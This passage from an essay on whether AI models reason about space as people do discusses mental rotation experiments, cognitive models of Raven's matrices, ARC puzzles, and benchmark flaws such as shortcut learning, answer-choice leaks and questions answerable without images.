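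AI researchers now use some of the reasoning that Anderson criticised. Luo, Gao and Deng (2025), in *Rethinking the Simulation vs. Rendering Dichotomy*, observe that evaluators treat mental rotation and similar tasks as tests of internal simulation because they assume that people solve them that way. But people with aphantasia, who report that they can't call up visual images at will, often do about as well at mental rotation as everyone else. They must represent space in some form, but Luo and colleagues suspect that it may be impossible to decide whether that form counts as imagery. If a good score at mental rotation doesn't establish that a person used a mental picture, it can hardly establish that a model did.

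### A machine that looks up its answers

Anderson's mimic does the same reasoning as the original in a different notation. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that does no reasoning. He was arguing against the view that a system is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to whatever anyone types.

Block imagined a machine that holds an hour-long conversation by looking up its replies. A typist can produce only a finite number of different sequences of sentences in an hour, so an enormous team could in principle list every sequence that reads as a conversation in which the second speaker talks sense. When an examiner types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second line. After each further sentence from the examiner, it repeats the search using the whole conversation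 so far. If the team makes no mistakes, the machine always has a sensible answer, yet Block judged that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because any wit in its replies comes from the programmers. He compared it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. But he allowed that an intelligent system could work differently from people. He thought it would be chauvinism to call Martians who traded with us and wrote for our journals unintelligent just because they drew inferences by quite different procedures. His example disqualifies only one way of producing answers. A reply to Block, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, disputes even this, and argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

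Block claimed only that such a machine is possible in principle, and it would be far too large to build in practice. The examiner may type anything, so the list needs replies even to nonsense. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ sequences of 20 words, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. A table for grid puzzles would also be too large. Ten colours can fill the 24 cells of the small test grid in 10²⁴ ways, far too many for the small network trained only on ARC grids to store.

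The machine therefore shows that, logically, no finite set of right answers guarantees that a system worked them out. It gives no reason to think that a system of feasible size could look up the answers to an open-ended supply of new puzzles. A model that solves puzzles written after its training ended must be computing the answers in some more compact way. There are several such ways, including the least-gap rule, which would fit in a few lines of code. But a table of answers to a few hundred published puzzles would fit on a phone, so lookup remains possible for any benchmark whose answers are public.

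### Which items count as evidence

Because a complete table is not feasible, we can only compare particular rules that a model might be using. A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a set of answers favours one rule over another. It is the probability of those answers if the model uses the first rule, divided by their probability if it uses the second.

Take an example with invented numbers. A model that uses the intended rule would get 90% of a benchmark's items right, because it slips now and then. A model that uses a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer only as long as conditions stay the same, would get 85%. The model under test gets 88 right out of 100:

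```
(0.90 / 0.85)^88 × (0.10 / 0.15)^12 ≈ 1.2
```

The result favours the intended rule by about 1.2 to 1, which is almost no evidence at all. Now the tester writes ten new items on which the shortcut usually leads to a wrong answer. The intended rule still predicts 90% correct, but the shortcut predicts only 20%. The model gets 8 right:

```
(0.90 / 0.20)^8 × (0.10 / 0.80)^2 ≈ 2,600
```

The model scored 80% on the ten items and 88% on the hundred, but its answers to the ten are about 2,600 times more likely if it uses the intended rule than if it uses the shortcut. If it does use the intended rule, it would take about 720 items of the original kind, on average, to produce evidence that strong. Someone who initially thought the shortcut a hundred times more likely should now favour the intended rule by about 26 to 1.

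The calculation multiplies probabilities, so it assumes that the answers are independent given the rule the model uses, meaning that success on one item doesn't change the probability of success on another. Ten recoloured copies of one puzzle could easily violate this assumption. If the model always got all ten right or all ten wrong, they would count as a single item, and success on all ten would favour the intended rule by only 4.5 to 1.

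The ratio also compares only two hypotheses. The test would support a third rule that predicts 90% on the ten new items as strongly as the intended one. In the extreme case, theories that match as perfectly as Anderson's give every answer the same probability, so each item multiplies the odds between them by 1, and no number of items would change those odds.

Whether the items separate the hypotheses therefore matters much more than how many items there are. The sliding puzzle has four candidate rules so far. The table shows how each would do on four test grids, assuming the solver makes no mistakes and learns from the demonstrations which colour moves, unless its rule picks the colour by the size of the digit.

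| Rule | One straight bar | Corner piece | One straight bar, with the two colours swapped throughout the puzzle | Two straight bars at different distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slide each object until it touches (intended) | right | right | right | right |
| Push the cells line by line | right | wrong | right | right |
| Move the shape with the lower digit | right | right | wrong | right |
| Move every cell by the least gap | right | right | right | wrong |

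All four rules would score the same on ten thousand grids with one straight bar in the original colours. The other three grids are enough to distinguish the intended rule from each of the alternatives.

The least-gap rule could be repaired to handle two bars by having the solver group adjoining red cells and measure the gap for each group separately. But the solver would then hold information about which cells belong together and use it to answer, so it would represent objects in the sense defined earlier, even if it stored them as digits. Anderson agreed with people who felt that his argument makes the distinction between two perfectly matched theories almost meaningless. Someone who wants to know whether a model will slide the pieces correctly in the next puzzle doesn't need to know which notation it uses.

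## What do cognitive models of spatial reasoning predict besides accuracy?

A cognitive model is an explicit account, often a program, of the steps and representations a person uses in a task. It therefore predicts how many answers will be right, which problems will take longest, which wrong answers will be common and what a solver will do first. Psychologists need the predictions beyond accuracy because people often solve spatial puzzles almost perfectly.

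In the sliding puzzle, a person can draw the right grid either by imagining the red piece moving one cell at a time or by seeing at once where it will end up. The first method should take longer when the gap is wider, while the second should take about the same time for any gap.

### Turning an object in the mind

The best-known evidence of this kind comes from mental rotation. In *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, Shepard and Metzler (1971) showed eight adults pairs of line drawings. Each drawing depicted ten cubes joined into a rigid arm with three right-angled bends. Half of the pairs showed the same object in different orientations, and the other half showed mirror-image objects that no rotation could make match. Each person judged 1,600 pairs, pulling one lever for "same" and another for "different" as fast as they could without making mistakes.

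Only 3.2% of the answers were wrong, so accuracy revealed almost nothing about the method. The response times revealed much more. When the two objects had the same orientation, people took about one second to recognise them as the same. The time then rose in a straight line with the angle between them, to between four and six seconds at 180°, depending on the person. On average, people seemed to turn the objects at about 60° per second:

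```
response time ≈ 1 second + angle / (60° per second)
```

People took roughly three seconds to respond when the angle was 120°. Response time increased linearly with the angle for each of the eight people, and Shepard and Metzler found no significant curvature.

A solver who compared lists of features would have no obvious reason to slow down as the angle grew. Mirror-image objects also have the same parts with the same lengths, so people couldn't decide by spotting a feature that only one object had. People slowed down about as much when the object had turned in depth as when the drawing had turned on the page, although a turn in depth changes the outlines far more. This suggests that people were working with a solid object rather than the flat drawing. All eight participants said they had imagined turning one object until it lined up with the other, and that they could not do so above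 a certain speed.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people in Shepard's experiments responded as if they were rotating a mental image at a steady rate, though his interpretation was contested. *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments* (Khazoum, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment by Lynn Cooper as the strongest behavioural evidence for mental rotation. Cooper asked people to imagine a shape turning at a certain speed, then showed them a test shape partway through. People responded quickly when its orientation matched the one their imagined shape should have reached, whatever that orientation was. Otherwise, their response times grew with the difference. This is good evidence that the mind passes through the orientations in between, but it doesn't show in what form the mind stores the object. As Anderson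 argued in the imagery debate, a list of statements can also contain an angle that changes in small steps.

### Same accuracy, different strategy

Not everyone's response times rise in a straight line with the angle of rotation. *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* describes a patient known as MX, who suddenly lost the ability to picture his wife's face or familiar scenes. He was as accurate at mental rotation as ten people of similar age and occupation. Their response times rose with the angle as usual, apart from a drop at 180°, but his rose between 0° and 40° and then stayed almost flat up to 160°. MX said he compared the angles between the objects by eye, which took longer overall but worked about as well at any orientation.

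Like MX, other people with aphantasia match everyone else's accuracy. *A Systematic Review of Aphantasia* finds that they sometimes exceed it but often take longer. They may be using non-visual methods, and one patient reported a strategy based on space and bodily movement. Even people with ordinary imagery use different methods for different material. According to *Effects of Stimulus Type and Strategy on Mental Rotation Network*, the time they need to judge a picture of a hand depends on how awkward the pictured position would be, because they imagine moving their own hand.

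There is therefore no single human method to compare an AI model with. If a model's processing time didn't depend on the angle, it would differ from most people and resemble MX.

### A model that turns objects in jumps

Khazoum and colleagues question whether even typical people mentally rotate an object steadily. They showed people pairs of objects like Shepard and Metzler's in virtual reality and, in one condition, let them turn one object with a thumbstick. The object disappeared while it turned, so they couldn't watch for a match. People averaged 1.05 turns per trial, typically large ones, and usually stopped with the objects still up to 45° apart. Then they answered quickly. If they had needed an exact match, they would have made small corrections before answering.

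The researchers concluded that people compare rough descriptions of the objects. In their theory, a description starts at the cube nearest the viewer and lists the direction of each step to the next cube, such as up, left or back. The list stays the same until the viewpoint crosses from one quarter of a full circle into another, so a solver only has to bring both objects into the same quarter and check whether the lists match.

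The model implements this theory with three neural networks. The first turns each picture into a three-dimensional spatial representation, and the second converts that representation into a list of directions. The third compares the two pictures' lists and either gives an answer or chooses a turn of 90° or 180°. If it chooses a turn, the model rotates the spatial representation, makes a new list and compares again. The model gets 96.1% of new pairs right, compared with 91.1% for people who could not turn the objects by hand and 95.3% for people who could.

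The theory also predicts how many turns a solver needs. If the starting orientation is random, two views that are 60° apart fall into different quarters two times out of three, because 60 is two-thirds of 90. Views that are 90° or more apart always do, but a single turn is enough to fix that:

| Angle between the objects | Turns the theory predicts | Turns the model made |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0.00 |
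| 60° | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| 120° | 1 | 1.03 |
| 180° | 1 | 1.03 |

If every turn takes the same time, response times should rise up to 90° and then level off. Khazoum and colleagues say their model explains an approximately straight line up to 120°, but not the further rise to 180°. This gap is serious because response times in Shepard and Metzler's data kept rising. The researchers suggest that larger turns may take longer, which would bring back some of the gradual rotation that the theory was meant to replace. The model also fails to predict individual trials. At any given angle, people who made more turns did not take longer, and the model did not make mistakes on the same pairs as people did.

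The researchers then trained the last network to answer "same" or "different" without turning the objects. Its accuracy was 97.0%, slightly higher than before. This version would rank above the one that turns objects on a leaderboard, although it no longer shows the behaviour the researchers set out to explain. Turning did help when they shrank the network to a single layer: accuracy was 96% with turns and 86% without. People may therefore turn objects because it lets them do the task with a simpler system, even though the task doesn't require turning.

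### Programs that solve Raven's matrices

Raven's matrices call for a rule, so a cognitive model of them has to explain how people find one. This small matrix has two rules:

```
○      □□     △△△
□      △△     ○○○
△      ○○     ?
```

The number of shapes rises by one from left to right, and every row contains circles, squares and triangles, so the missing entry is three squares. Someone who finds only the rule about number might choose three circles, and this mistake would show which rule they had found.

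Carpenter, Just and Shell (1990), in *What One Intelligence Test Measures*, recorded college students' eye movements and spoken comments while they worked on the advanced version of the test. The students compared neighbouring figures in pairs, found one rule, and then went back to look for the next. Five kinds of rule covered most of the problems:

- a feature stays the same along a row;
- a feature grows or shrinks by steps along a row;
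- the third figure is the sum or the difference of the other two;
- three values of a feature each appear once in every row;
- two figures in a row share a value that the remaining figure lacks.

The researchers wrote two programs to explain why some students did better than others. FAIRAVEN imitated the median student and solved 23 of 34 problems. It lacks the last rule on the list, which is the most abstract because the solver has to treat the absence of something as a value. It also can't organise its work, so it has trouble with problems that combine several rules. BETTERAVEN imitated the best students and solved 32. It has all five rules and a goal monitor, which selects what to work on next, records what remains to be explained and backs up when an attempt fails.

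This claim about why people fail can be tested without using the total score. It predicts that problems with more rules will take longer and produce more errors, and they did. When Carpenter and colleagues weakened BETTERAVEN by removing abstract rules or room to store goals, its failures became more like those of weaker students. The theory also implies that people who lose track of their goals in Raven's matrices should do so on other tasks. The researchers tested this with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move discs between pegs by setting goals within goals but don't have to discover any rules. Errors on the two tests correlated at 0.77.

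Both programs start from handwritten descriptions of the figures, so they don't explain how people see the figures. *Modeling Visual Problem Solving as Analogical Reasoning* (Lovett and Forbus, 2017) models part of that process with a program that starts from drawings and generates its own descriptions of the shapes and the relations between them. The program then uses structure mapping, which matches two descriptions by lining up their relations, so "a circle inside a square" can correspond to "a dot inside a triangle". It compares the figures within a row to find what changes and what stays the same, compares that pattern with the next row's, and looks for an answer that gives the last row the same pattern.

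When two figures fail to line up, for example because a cross is described as a single shape in one and as two bars in the other, the program changes a description and tries again. It solved 56 of the 60 problems on the standard test, which would put it at about the 75th percentile of American adults. Problems that were hard for the program were also hard for people, especially those where it had to describe a figure in a new way or work with more abstract differences.

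FAIRAVEN and BETTERAVEN explain much of the difficulty by the need to keep track of goals, whereas Lovett and Forbus's program explains more of it by the need to find the right description. An AI model could match the scores of all three programs without having either difficulty. If it writes out its reasoning, it can keep its goals in the text, so it should be less likely than people to forget a third rule. A researcher testing whether it solves matrices as people do would have to check whether extra rules and awkward descriptions also make its errors more common, and whether its wrong answers leave out the same parts of the solution.

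### What people do on ARC puzzles

People have to build their answers in ARC, so researchers can follow their work more closely than in a multiple-choice test. *H-ARC* (LeGris et al., 2024) recorded every click people made on the 800 public tasks. On the evaluation tasks, people who succeeded usually did so on the first attempt and needed 1.4 attempts on average.

The researchers also used the clicks to estimate how long people spent thinking, by adding up the pauses between actions. The total averaged 1 minute 6 seconds per training task and 1 minute 37 seconds per evaluation task, which were harder. LeGris and colleagues take this as evidence that the evaluation rules require more mental work to infer. The pauses may also include time spent checking cells or deciding where to click, so they measure that work only approximately.

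The order of the clicks could be more useful than the total time. If the sliding puzzle contained two red pieces side by side, a person who thinks of them as objects would probably draw one whole piece and then the other, but a person who works line by line would fill in part of each piece before going down to the next row. The finished grids could be identical. Click order is weak evidence if the person worked out the whole answer before the first click, since they can then draw it in any order.

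### Where people slow down, models make mistakes

In *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning*, Budny, Ghods and colleagues (2025) used people's response times to predict the accuracy of vision-language models, which take images and text as input. People handle complicated pictures by looking at one part after another, which takes time. The researchers proposed that models are poor at this step-by-step visual work, so their accuracy should be lowest where people are slowest. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen2.5-VL on geometry, counting and mental rotation.

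In the geometry task, the solver had to find which of six images lacked a concept the other five shared, such as parallel lines or a circle touching a line. Across 37 concepts, people's average response time and the models' average accuracy correlated at −0.73. Concepts that took more elements to construct slowed people down and lowered the models' accuracy.

This correlation fits the researchers' explanation but doesn't establish it. People's accuracy and the models' accuracy were also correlated, at 0.75. If the odd one out is hard to notice, people will hesitate and models will make mistakes, even if neither is working through a sequence of steps. The analysis relates people's time to the models' accuracy, so it doesn't measure how the models worked.

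The counting task is more revealing because the researchers changed one thing at a time. Solvers counted one to eight irregular shapes, which either overlapped or stood apart and were either the same colour or different colours. Budny and colleagues also gave the tasks to three models trained to reason at length in text: o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

| Shapes | People | Reasoning models |
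|---|---|---|
| Apart, different colours | 98.5% | 99.7% |
| Apart, same colour | 98.7% | 95.6% |
| Overlapping, different colours | 71.8% | 72.1% |
| Overlapping, same colour | 69.9% | 43.9% |

People and reasoning models scored nearly the same when counting overlapping shapes in different colours. Without the colours, people did about as well, but the models' score fell by 28 points. Budny and colleagues argue that colours let a model refer to each shape in words ("the red one, the green one") and so count them in its text. People can keep the shapes apart by attending to their positions. A benchmark with only differently coloured shapes would have shown human-level counting but not this difference.

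The rotation task used flat, letter-like shapes, and the solver had to decide whether two shapes were the same or mirror images. People took longer as the angle between the shapes grew and were right 79.6% of the time. The four original models averaged 56.7% and the reasoning models 58.1%, where guessing would give 50%. Over angles up to 90°, model accuracy tended to fall as people's response time rose, with a correlation of −0.88. A model that never rotates anything could produce this pattern, because a shape overlaps less with the original the further it is turned.

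Finally, Budny and colleagues let o3 use image tools, such as cropping and rotating. On 100 of the harder rotation trials, o3 was right 88.8% of the time, compared with 75.2% for people and 48.4% for the reasoning models without tools. The researchers call this causal evidence that the models had lacked step-by-step visual processing. The result does show that software could supply the missing operation, but o3 beat people at mental rotation only by having a program rotate the picture.

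### Giving a model an external imagination

An image tool can rotate a flat letter, but rotating a solid object reveals sides that the original image doesn't show. Hayashi and Hirata (2026) built an "imagery module" for solid objects in *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models*. The module stores each object in three dimensions, rotates it on command (for example, 30° to the left) and returns a picture of the new view. If models fail at mental rotation only because they can't hold and rotate an object internally, the module should largely solve the problem.

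The test had 40 questions. Each showed a small stack of cubes and three alternatives, and the model had to say which alternative was not a rotation of the original. People score about 79%, and guessing would give 33%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 50% without the tool, and the five other models tested scored between 20% and 40%. With the tool, GPT-5.2 scored between 50% and 62.5% over ten runs. The newer GPT-5.4 did no better, at 45% to 52%.

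Hayashi and Hirata then varied what the tool could do. When GPT-5.2 could ask for a series of views all the way round an object, it still scored only 52.5%. When it could reset the objects to a standard orientation, so that identical objects looked identical, it scored between 85% and 97.5%. The model could therefore compare two pictures and choose the odd one out, but it couldn't use the views to work out how to align the objects. In a separate test, the researchers turned an object by 15° in each of six directions, and GPT-5.2 identified the direction correctly only once.

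The rise from 50% to 62.5% is a difference of five answers out of 40, so the tool's benefit is uncertain. The effect of the reset is much too large to be due to chance. Hayashi and Hirata call the deficit "functional aphantasia", a metaphor that is misleading because people with aphantasia are usually good at mental rotation. MX could not form a mental picture, but he could still see how two objects were oriented relative to each other, which GPT-5.2 failed to do.

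*Mind the Gap* (Stogiannidis, McDonagh and Tsaftaris, 2025) found that 13 models, including OpenAI's early reasoning model o1, scored close to chance on mental rotation. A more recent test suggests that performance depends heavily on whether the model can put the problem into words. *Agentic AI with Structured CoT for Enhancing AI's Spatial Intelligence* (Monjoree and Yan, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 on 30 questions. Each question shows one object before and after a rotation, and the solver must apply the same rotation to a second object and choose the result from five pictures.

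GPT-5.6 got 13.3% right, below the 20% expected from guessing. Undergraduates average 63.6%. The researchers then told the model to describe a distinctive feature of the object, state how the feature moved, predict in words where the matching feature of the second object would go, and check each option against the prediction. With this procedure, or a variant of it, the model scored between 40% and 48%. When the researchers also drew labelled x, y and z axes on the pictures, it scored between 96% and 100%. The axes alone raised its score only to 26.7%.

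With labelled axes, a rotation becomes a statement such as "the side that faced along x now faces along y", and the model can apply it to another object without imagining anything turn. One reason for caution is that the questions and answers are available online. The researchers told the model not to search for them, but it may have seen them in training. However, memorised answers would not easily explain why it did so badly on the plain version. Monjoree and Yan also tried one sample question on the newer GPT-6 Astra. Its explanation was inaccurate, but one question is little evidence about that model.

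A model that scores 100% with the axes but 13.3% with neither the axes nor the procedure has a reliable method for the version with the axes. People can solve the plain version, which suggests that they don't depend on the same method, even though the questions and correct answers are identical.

### Can tokens stand in for response time?

If researchers could time a model's reasoning, they could check whether the time rises linearly with the angle of rotation, as Shepard and Metzler found in people. Seconds are a poor measure because they depend on the hardware, so many researchers instead count tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. A reasoning model's trace, the text it writes before it answers, is usually longer for harder problems.

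MIT News' *The cost of thinking* describes a study in which Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and their colleagues gave people and reasoning models seven types of problem. Within each type, the models wrote more tokens on the problems that took people longer. Arithmetic was the least demanding type for both people and models, and ARC puzzles the most. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) reports correlations from 0.34 to 0.89, but notes that they don't establish any link between the algorithms that people and models use.

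Some of the agreement between people and models on which problems take longer may have nothing to do with reasoning. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found that problem length alone correlated at 0.67 with people's response times, presumably because longer texts take longer to read. It still found a relationship between people and models after removing the effect of length. Grid size could have a similar effect in ARC, since a larger grid gives people more cells to fill in and models more digits to process. Two solvers would then slow down on the same puzzles even if they used entirely different rules.

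Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed the ARC data of LeGris and colleagues together with traces from open-weight reasoning models. The models wrote more on puzzles that took people longer, but the correlations were weak, between 0.16 and 0.30. Within the same puzzle, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, whereas the models' failed attempts had longer traces than their successful ones. Each model tried each puzzle only once, so the comparison for models is between those that solved a puzzle and those that didn't.

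Wang's explanation is that people often give up on a puzzle when they stop making progress, whereas models keep writing. Many of the people who failed quickly had made few changes to the grid, though others failed after a lot of work. A long trace can therefore mean that the solution needed many steps or that the model never found one. Response times are similarly ambiguous, but Shepard and Metzler could largely avoid this problem because their subjects almost always answered correctly.

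Token counts also depend on the model. *PotARCin* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 used about as many tokens as OpenAI's and Google's competing models on ARC-AGI-1 tasks, but roughly twice as many on another set of ARC-style tasks. Comparing raw counts across models is therefore risky. Comparing counts within one model looks safer, and *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that the match with human response times doesn't change with how much reasoning a model is set to do. That study left out ARC, on the grounds that its puzzles depend more on visual and spatial knowledge than on reasoning in language.

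It is also unclear how much of the written text contributes to the answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes an experiment in which removing half of a reasoning trace barely hurt performance. But the text as a whole does seem to matter, since *PotARCin* found that Claude's accuracy on complete ARC-AGI-1 tasks fell from 37.6% to 21.8% without a thinking budget. Both findings could be true if some of the written steps are necessary and others are padding. In that case, the number of tokens would be a poor measure of how many steps produced the answer.

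Token counts are thus a reasonable measure of how hard a problem is for a given model. Using them to identify the model's method would require an experiment more like Shepard and Metzler's, which varies one quantity and keeps everything else the same. In the sliding puzzle, a researcher could change only the width of the gap and keep the grid and the pieces the same size. The model should write more as the gap widens if it moves the piece one cell at a time in its text, but not if it subtracts one column number from another.

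However, only a rising token count would be informative, because the count doesn't include the much larger amount of computation a model does to produce each token. If the count stayed flat, the model might have subtracted two numbers, or it might have moved the piece step by step without writing the steps down.

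## How can a model pass without the ability being tested?

A control experiment can check whether a solver succeeded by a method other than the one its testers have in mind. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, describes the classic case of Clever Hans, a horse that admirers in Germany hailed in 1904 as the first thinking animal. Hans did arithmetic, read clocks, recognised playing cards and named the composers of pieces of music, tapping a hoof to give a number or choose an option. Some observers suspected that his trainer was signalling to him, but Hans did well even when the trainer was away, and an official study that year declared his abilities genuine.

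In 1907 the psychologist Oscar Pfungst showed that the horse Hans failed if the questioner didn't know the answer or if Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans had been watching for slight, unconscious changes in the questioner's expression and using them to decide when to stop tapping. Pfungst made these expressions even when he tried not to.

Sending the trainer away had ruled out one trick, but Hans still faced someone who knew the answer, so he could have passed either by calculating or by reading faces. Pfungst's questions worked because a horse could pass them only by calculating.

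### Shortcut learning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes the same problem in AI. A network that has learned a shortcut does well only while conditions stay the same. In one example, a small network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same placement, but once the shapes could appear in any corner, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to use the shapes' location instead of their appearance. It could also have told them apart by counting white pixels, because the moons were smaller.

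Developers usually keep a random part of the data out of training and test the network on it. This detects a network that has only memorised its training pictures, but not one that uses a shortcut, because the held-back pictures contain the same regularities as the rest.

Real data contain unintended shortcuts. One network detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did much worse on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and to combine that with how common pneumonia was there. Geirhos and colleagues explain that training favours any feature that separates the categories, and that the usual training objective does little to make a network learn others once a simple one works. Collecting more data seldom helps, since the larger dataset usually contains the same shortcuts.

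"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" recommends that researchers not credit a network with a high-level ability if shortcut learning can adequately explain what it did. This adapts a rule that the psychologist Lloyd Morgan proposed for animals in 1903. The rule is a good reason to run a control experiment, but researchers still need to run one.

### RAVEN: a puzzle with the answer in the answer choices

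In 2019, Zhang, Gao and colleagues released RAVEN, a set of 70,000 computer-generated puzzles in the style of Raven's matrices. Each puzzle offers eight choices for the missing figure, and the rules concern attributes such as the shape, size, colour and number of the objects. People solved about 84% of a sample of the puzzles, and a network called CoPINet reached 91% before the end of 2019.

The program that generated RAVEN made each wrong answer by copying the right one and changing a single attribute. Suppose the right answer is a large black triangle. The left-hand column shows a set of choices made in this way, and the right-hand column a set made by a later, repaired method:

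| RAVEN | Repaired version |
|---|---|
| **large black triangle** | **large black triangle** |
| large black square | large black square |
| large black circle | large white triangle |
| large black pentagon | large white square |
| small black triangle | small black triangle |
| medium black triangle | small black square |
| large white triangle | small white triangle |
| large grey triangle | small white square |

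In the left-hand column, five of the eight figures are triangles, six are large and six are black. A solver that picks the most common value of each attribute will choose the large black triangle without seeing the puzzle.

In *Stratified Rule-Aware Network for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, Hu, Ma and colleagues (2021) exposed this flaw by training networks on the answer choices alone, where guessing would score 12.5%. A standard image-recognition network scored about 72%, and CoPINet scored about 94%, slightly more than with the whole puzzle. CoPINet compares the choices with one another, which probably makes the vote easy to learn.

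The eight answer choices in I-RAVEN, the repaired dataset, combine the correct value and one alternative for each of three attributes. Each value appears in four choices, so picking the most common values no longer reveals the answer. Networks that saw only the choices fell to roughly chance. CoPINet, retrained on I-RAVEN and shown the whole puzzle, scored 46%.

The repair didn't make the reasoning harder, because in both columns a solver who works out the right shape, size and colour can reject all seven wrong answers. The drop from 91% to 46% therefore suggests that CoPINet had learned far less about the matrices than its original score implied. It had still learned something, since 46% is well above chance. Later networks scored above 90% on the repaired puzzles.

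ARC is safe from this particular flaw because the solver has to build the answer instead of choosing it.

### Answering without the image

Most benchmarks for vision-language models pair a picture with a written question and often a list of options, so the text may give the answer away. Testers can check for this by removing the picture. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which introduces a Polish benchmark, also includes a separate test that removes only the question, because models can sometimes pick the right option from the list alone.

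Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, removed the images from well-known benchmarks without telling the models that anything was missing. Models often respond to such questions by confidently describing a picture that doesn't exist. The table gives the accuracy of two of them on college-level questions (MMMU-Pro), medical questions (MedXpertQA-MM) and microscopy questions (MicroVQA):

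| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without images | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 25% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 20% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 20% |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 20% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 20% |

These results are striking because MMMU-Pro's creators had already removed questions that text-only models could answer. But some of the right answers are lucky guesses. If GPT-5.1 guessed at random whenever it didn't know the answer from the text, it would have needed to know the answers to only about 31% of MMMU-Pro questions to score 47.9%. Asadi and colleagues also write that, for every model they tested, accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them. Their counts for Gemini 3 Pro contradict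 this on two benchmarks. On MicroVQA, for example, it scored 32% without images and gained 37 points with them.

They then deleted every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image, which removed about three-quarters of each benchmark. That share overstates how many questions are flawed, because if three models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right on 58% of questions. GPT-5.1 had answered none of the remaining questions correctly without the image, but with it got 67.1% of those in MMMU-Pro right, so it clearly used many of the pictures. On the remaining MicroVQA questions it scored only 15.4%, which is below chance. Perhaps it often repeated the wrong answer it had chosen from the text alone.

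The wording of the control also affects the result. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. A tester who uses that wording will find fewer of the questions that a model can answer without the image.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, explain why training doesn't prevent this. A model's loss is the quantity that training tries to reduce, and a model that ignores images pays only a limited penalty:

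```
lowest loss without using the image − lowest loss using it
    = information the image adds about the answer,
      once the question is known
```

If a model can work out most answers from the questions alone, removing the images barely lowers its accuracy. Ahmed and colleagues tested ten domains, including chest X-rays and video frames, and found that access to the image raised accuracy by 1 to 77 percentage points, depending on the domain.

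On some benchmarks, models score much lower without the images. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) gave six small open-weight models questions about 540 images from existing benchmarks. The models answered 40% to 69% of the questions correctly with the images and 5% to 9% without them.

### Flawed items, leaked answers and training for the format

A model can do well without the image because the test questions are flawed, because it saw them in training, or because it trained on many others of the same kind. These causes often occur together but need different remedies.

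In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose a way to find flawed questions before a benchmark is released. They split the questions into five parts, train a text-only language model on the questions and answers in four of them, and test it on the fifth, repeating this until every part has been used as the test. In each round, the model sees no images and is tested only on questions it wasn't trained on, so a large gain over its untrained score suggests that the text contains patterns other models could learn too.

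| Benchmark | Score before training | Score after training on the other questions |
|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (rooms filmed on video) | 24.7 | 42.7 |
| CV-Bench (objects in photographs) | 47.3 | 60.3 |
| MMStar (filtered to require images) | 24.2 | 29.5 |
| MMMU (college subjects) | 34.2 | 33.6 |

VSI-Bench is meant to test spatial understanding, but "2" is the right answer to more than half of its counting questions. In CV-Bench, a model has to pick which of two objects is closer to the camera. "Books" are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that include them, and a bookcase is never the closer object in the 42 questions that include one. Like RAVEN's majority vote, these patterns can be seen only by looking at many items together.

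The text-only model learned little from MMMU's other questions, yet GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without the images. Brown and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's score to knowledge from its original training. Their method doesn't show whether that is general knowledge, such as the usual height of a refrigerator, or a memory of MMMU itself, which is public.

Asadi and colleagues found that models scored higher when the prompt merely named the benchmark, which hints that test data had leaked into their training. But the name could also cue the benchmark's usual patterns. New questions of the same kind, written after a model's training ended, would provide better evidence. The model should do worse on them if it had memorised the old questions, but about as well as before if it had learned the patterns.

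Developers can train a model for a benchmark's format even if none of the test questions have leaked. Brown and colleagues used VSI-Bench's templates to generate 10,000 new questions about other rooms and trained a video model on them. Its score on VSI-Bench rose from 36.7 to 57.1, but its score without the video rose almost as much, from 25.9 to 44.7. The higher score therefore doesn't show that the model had become much better at understanding space.

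The researchers then filtered out 54% of the benchmark's questions, mainly those whose answers were easy to predict from answer statistics. On the remaining questions, the same training raised the score by 17.4 points with the video and by 11.7 without it, so the training had also taught the model to make some use of the video. Removing the same number of questions at random did not widen the gap between the two scores.

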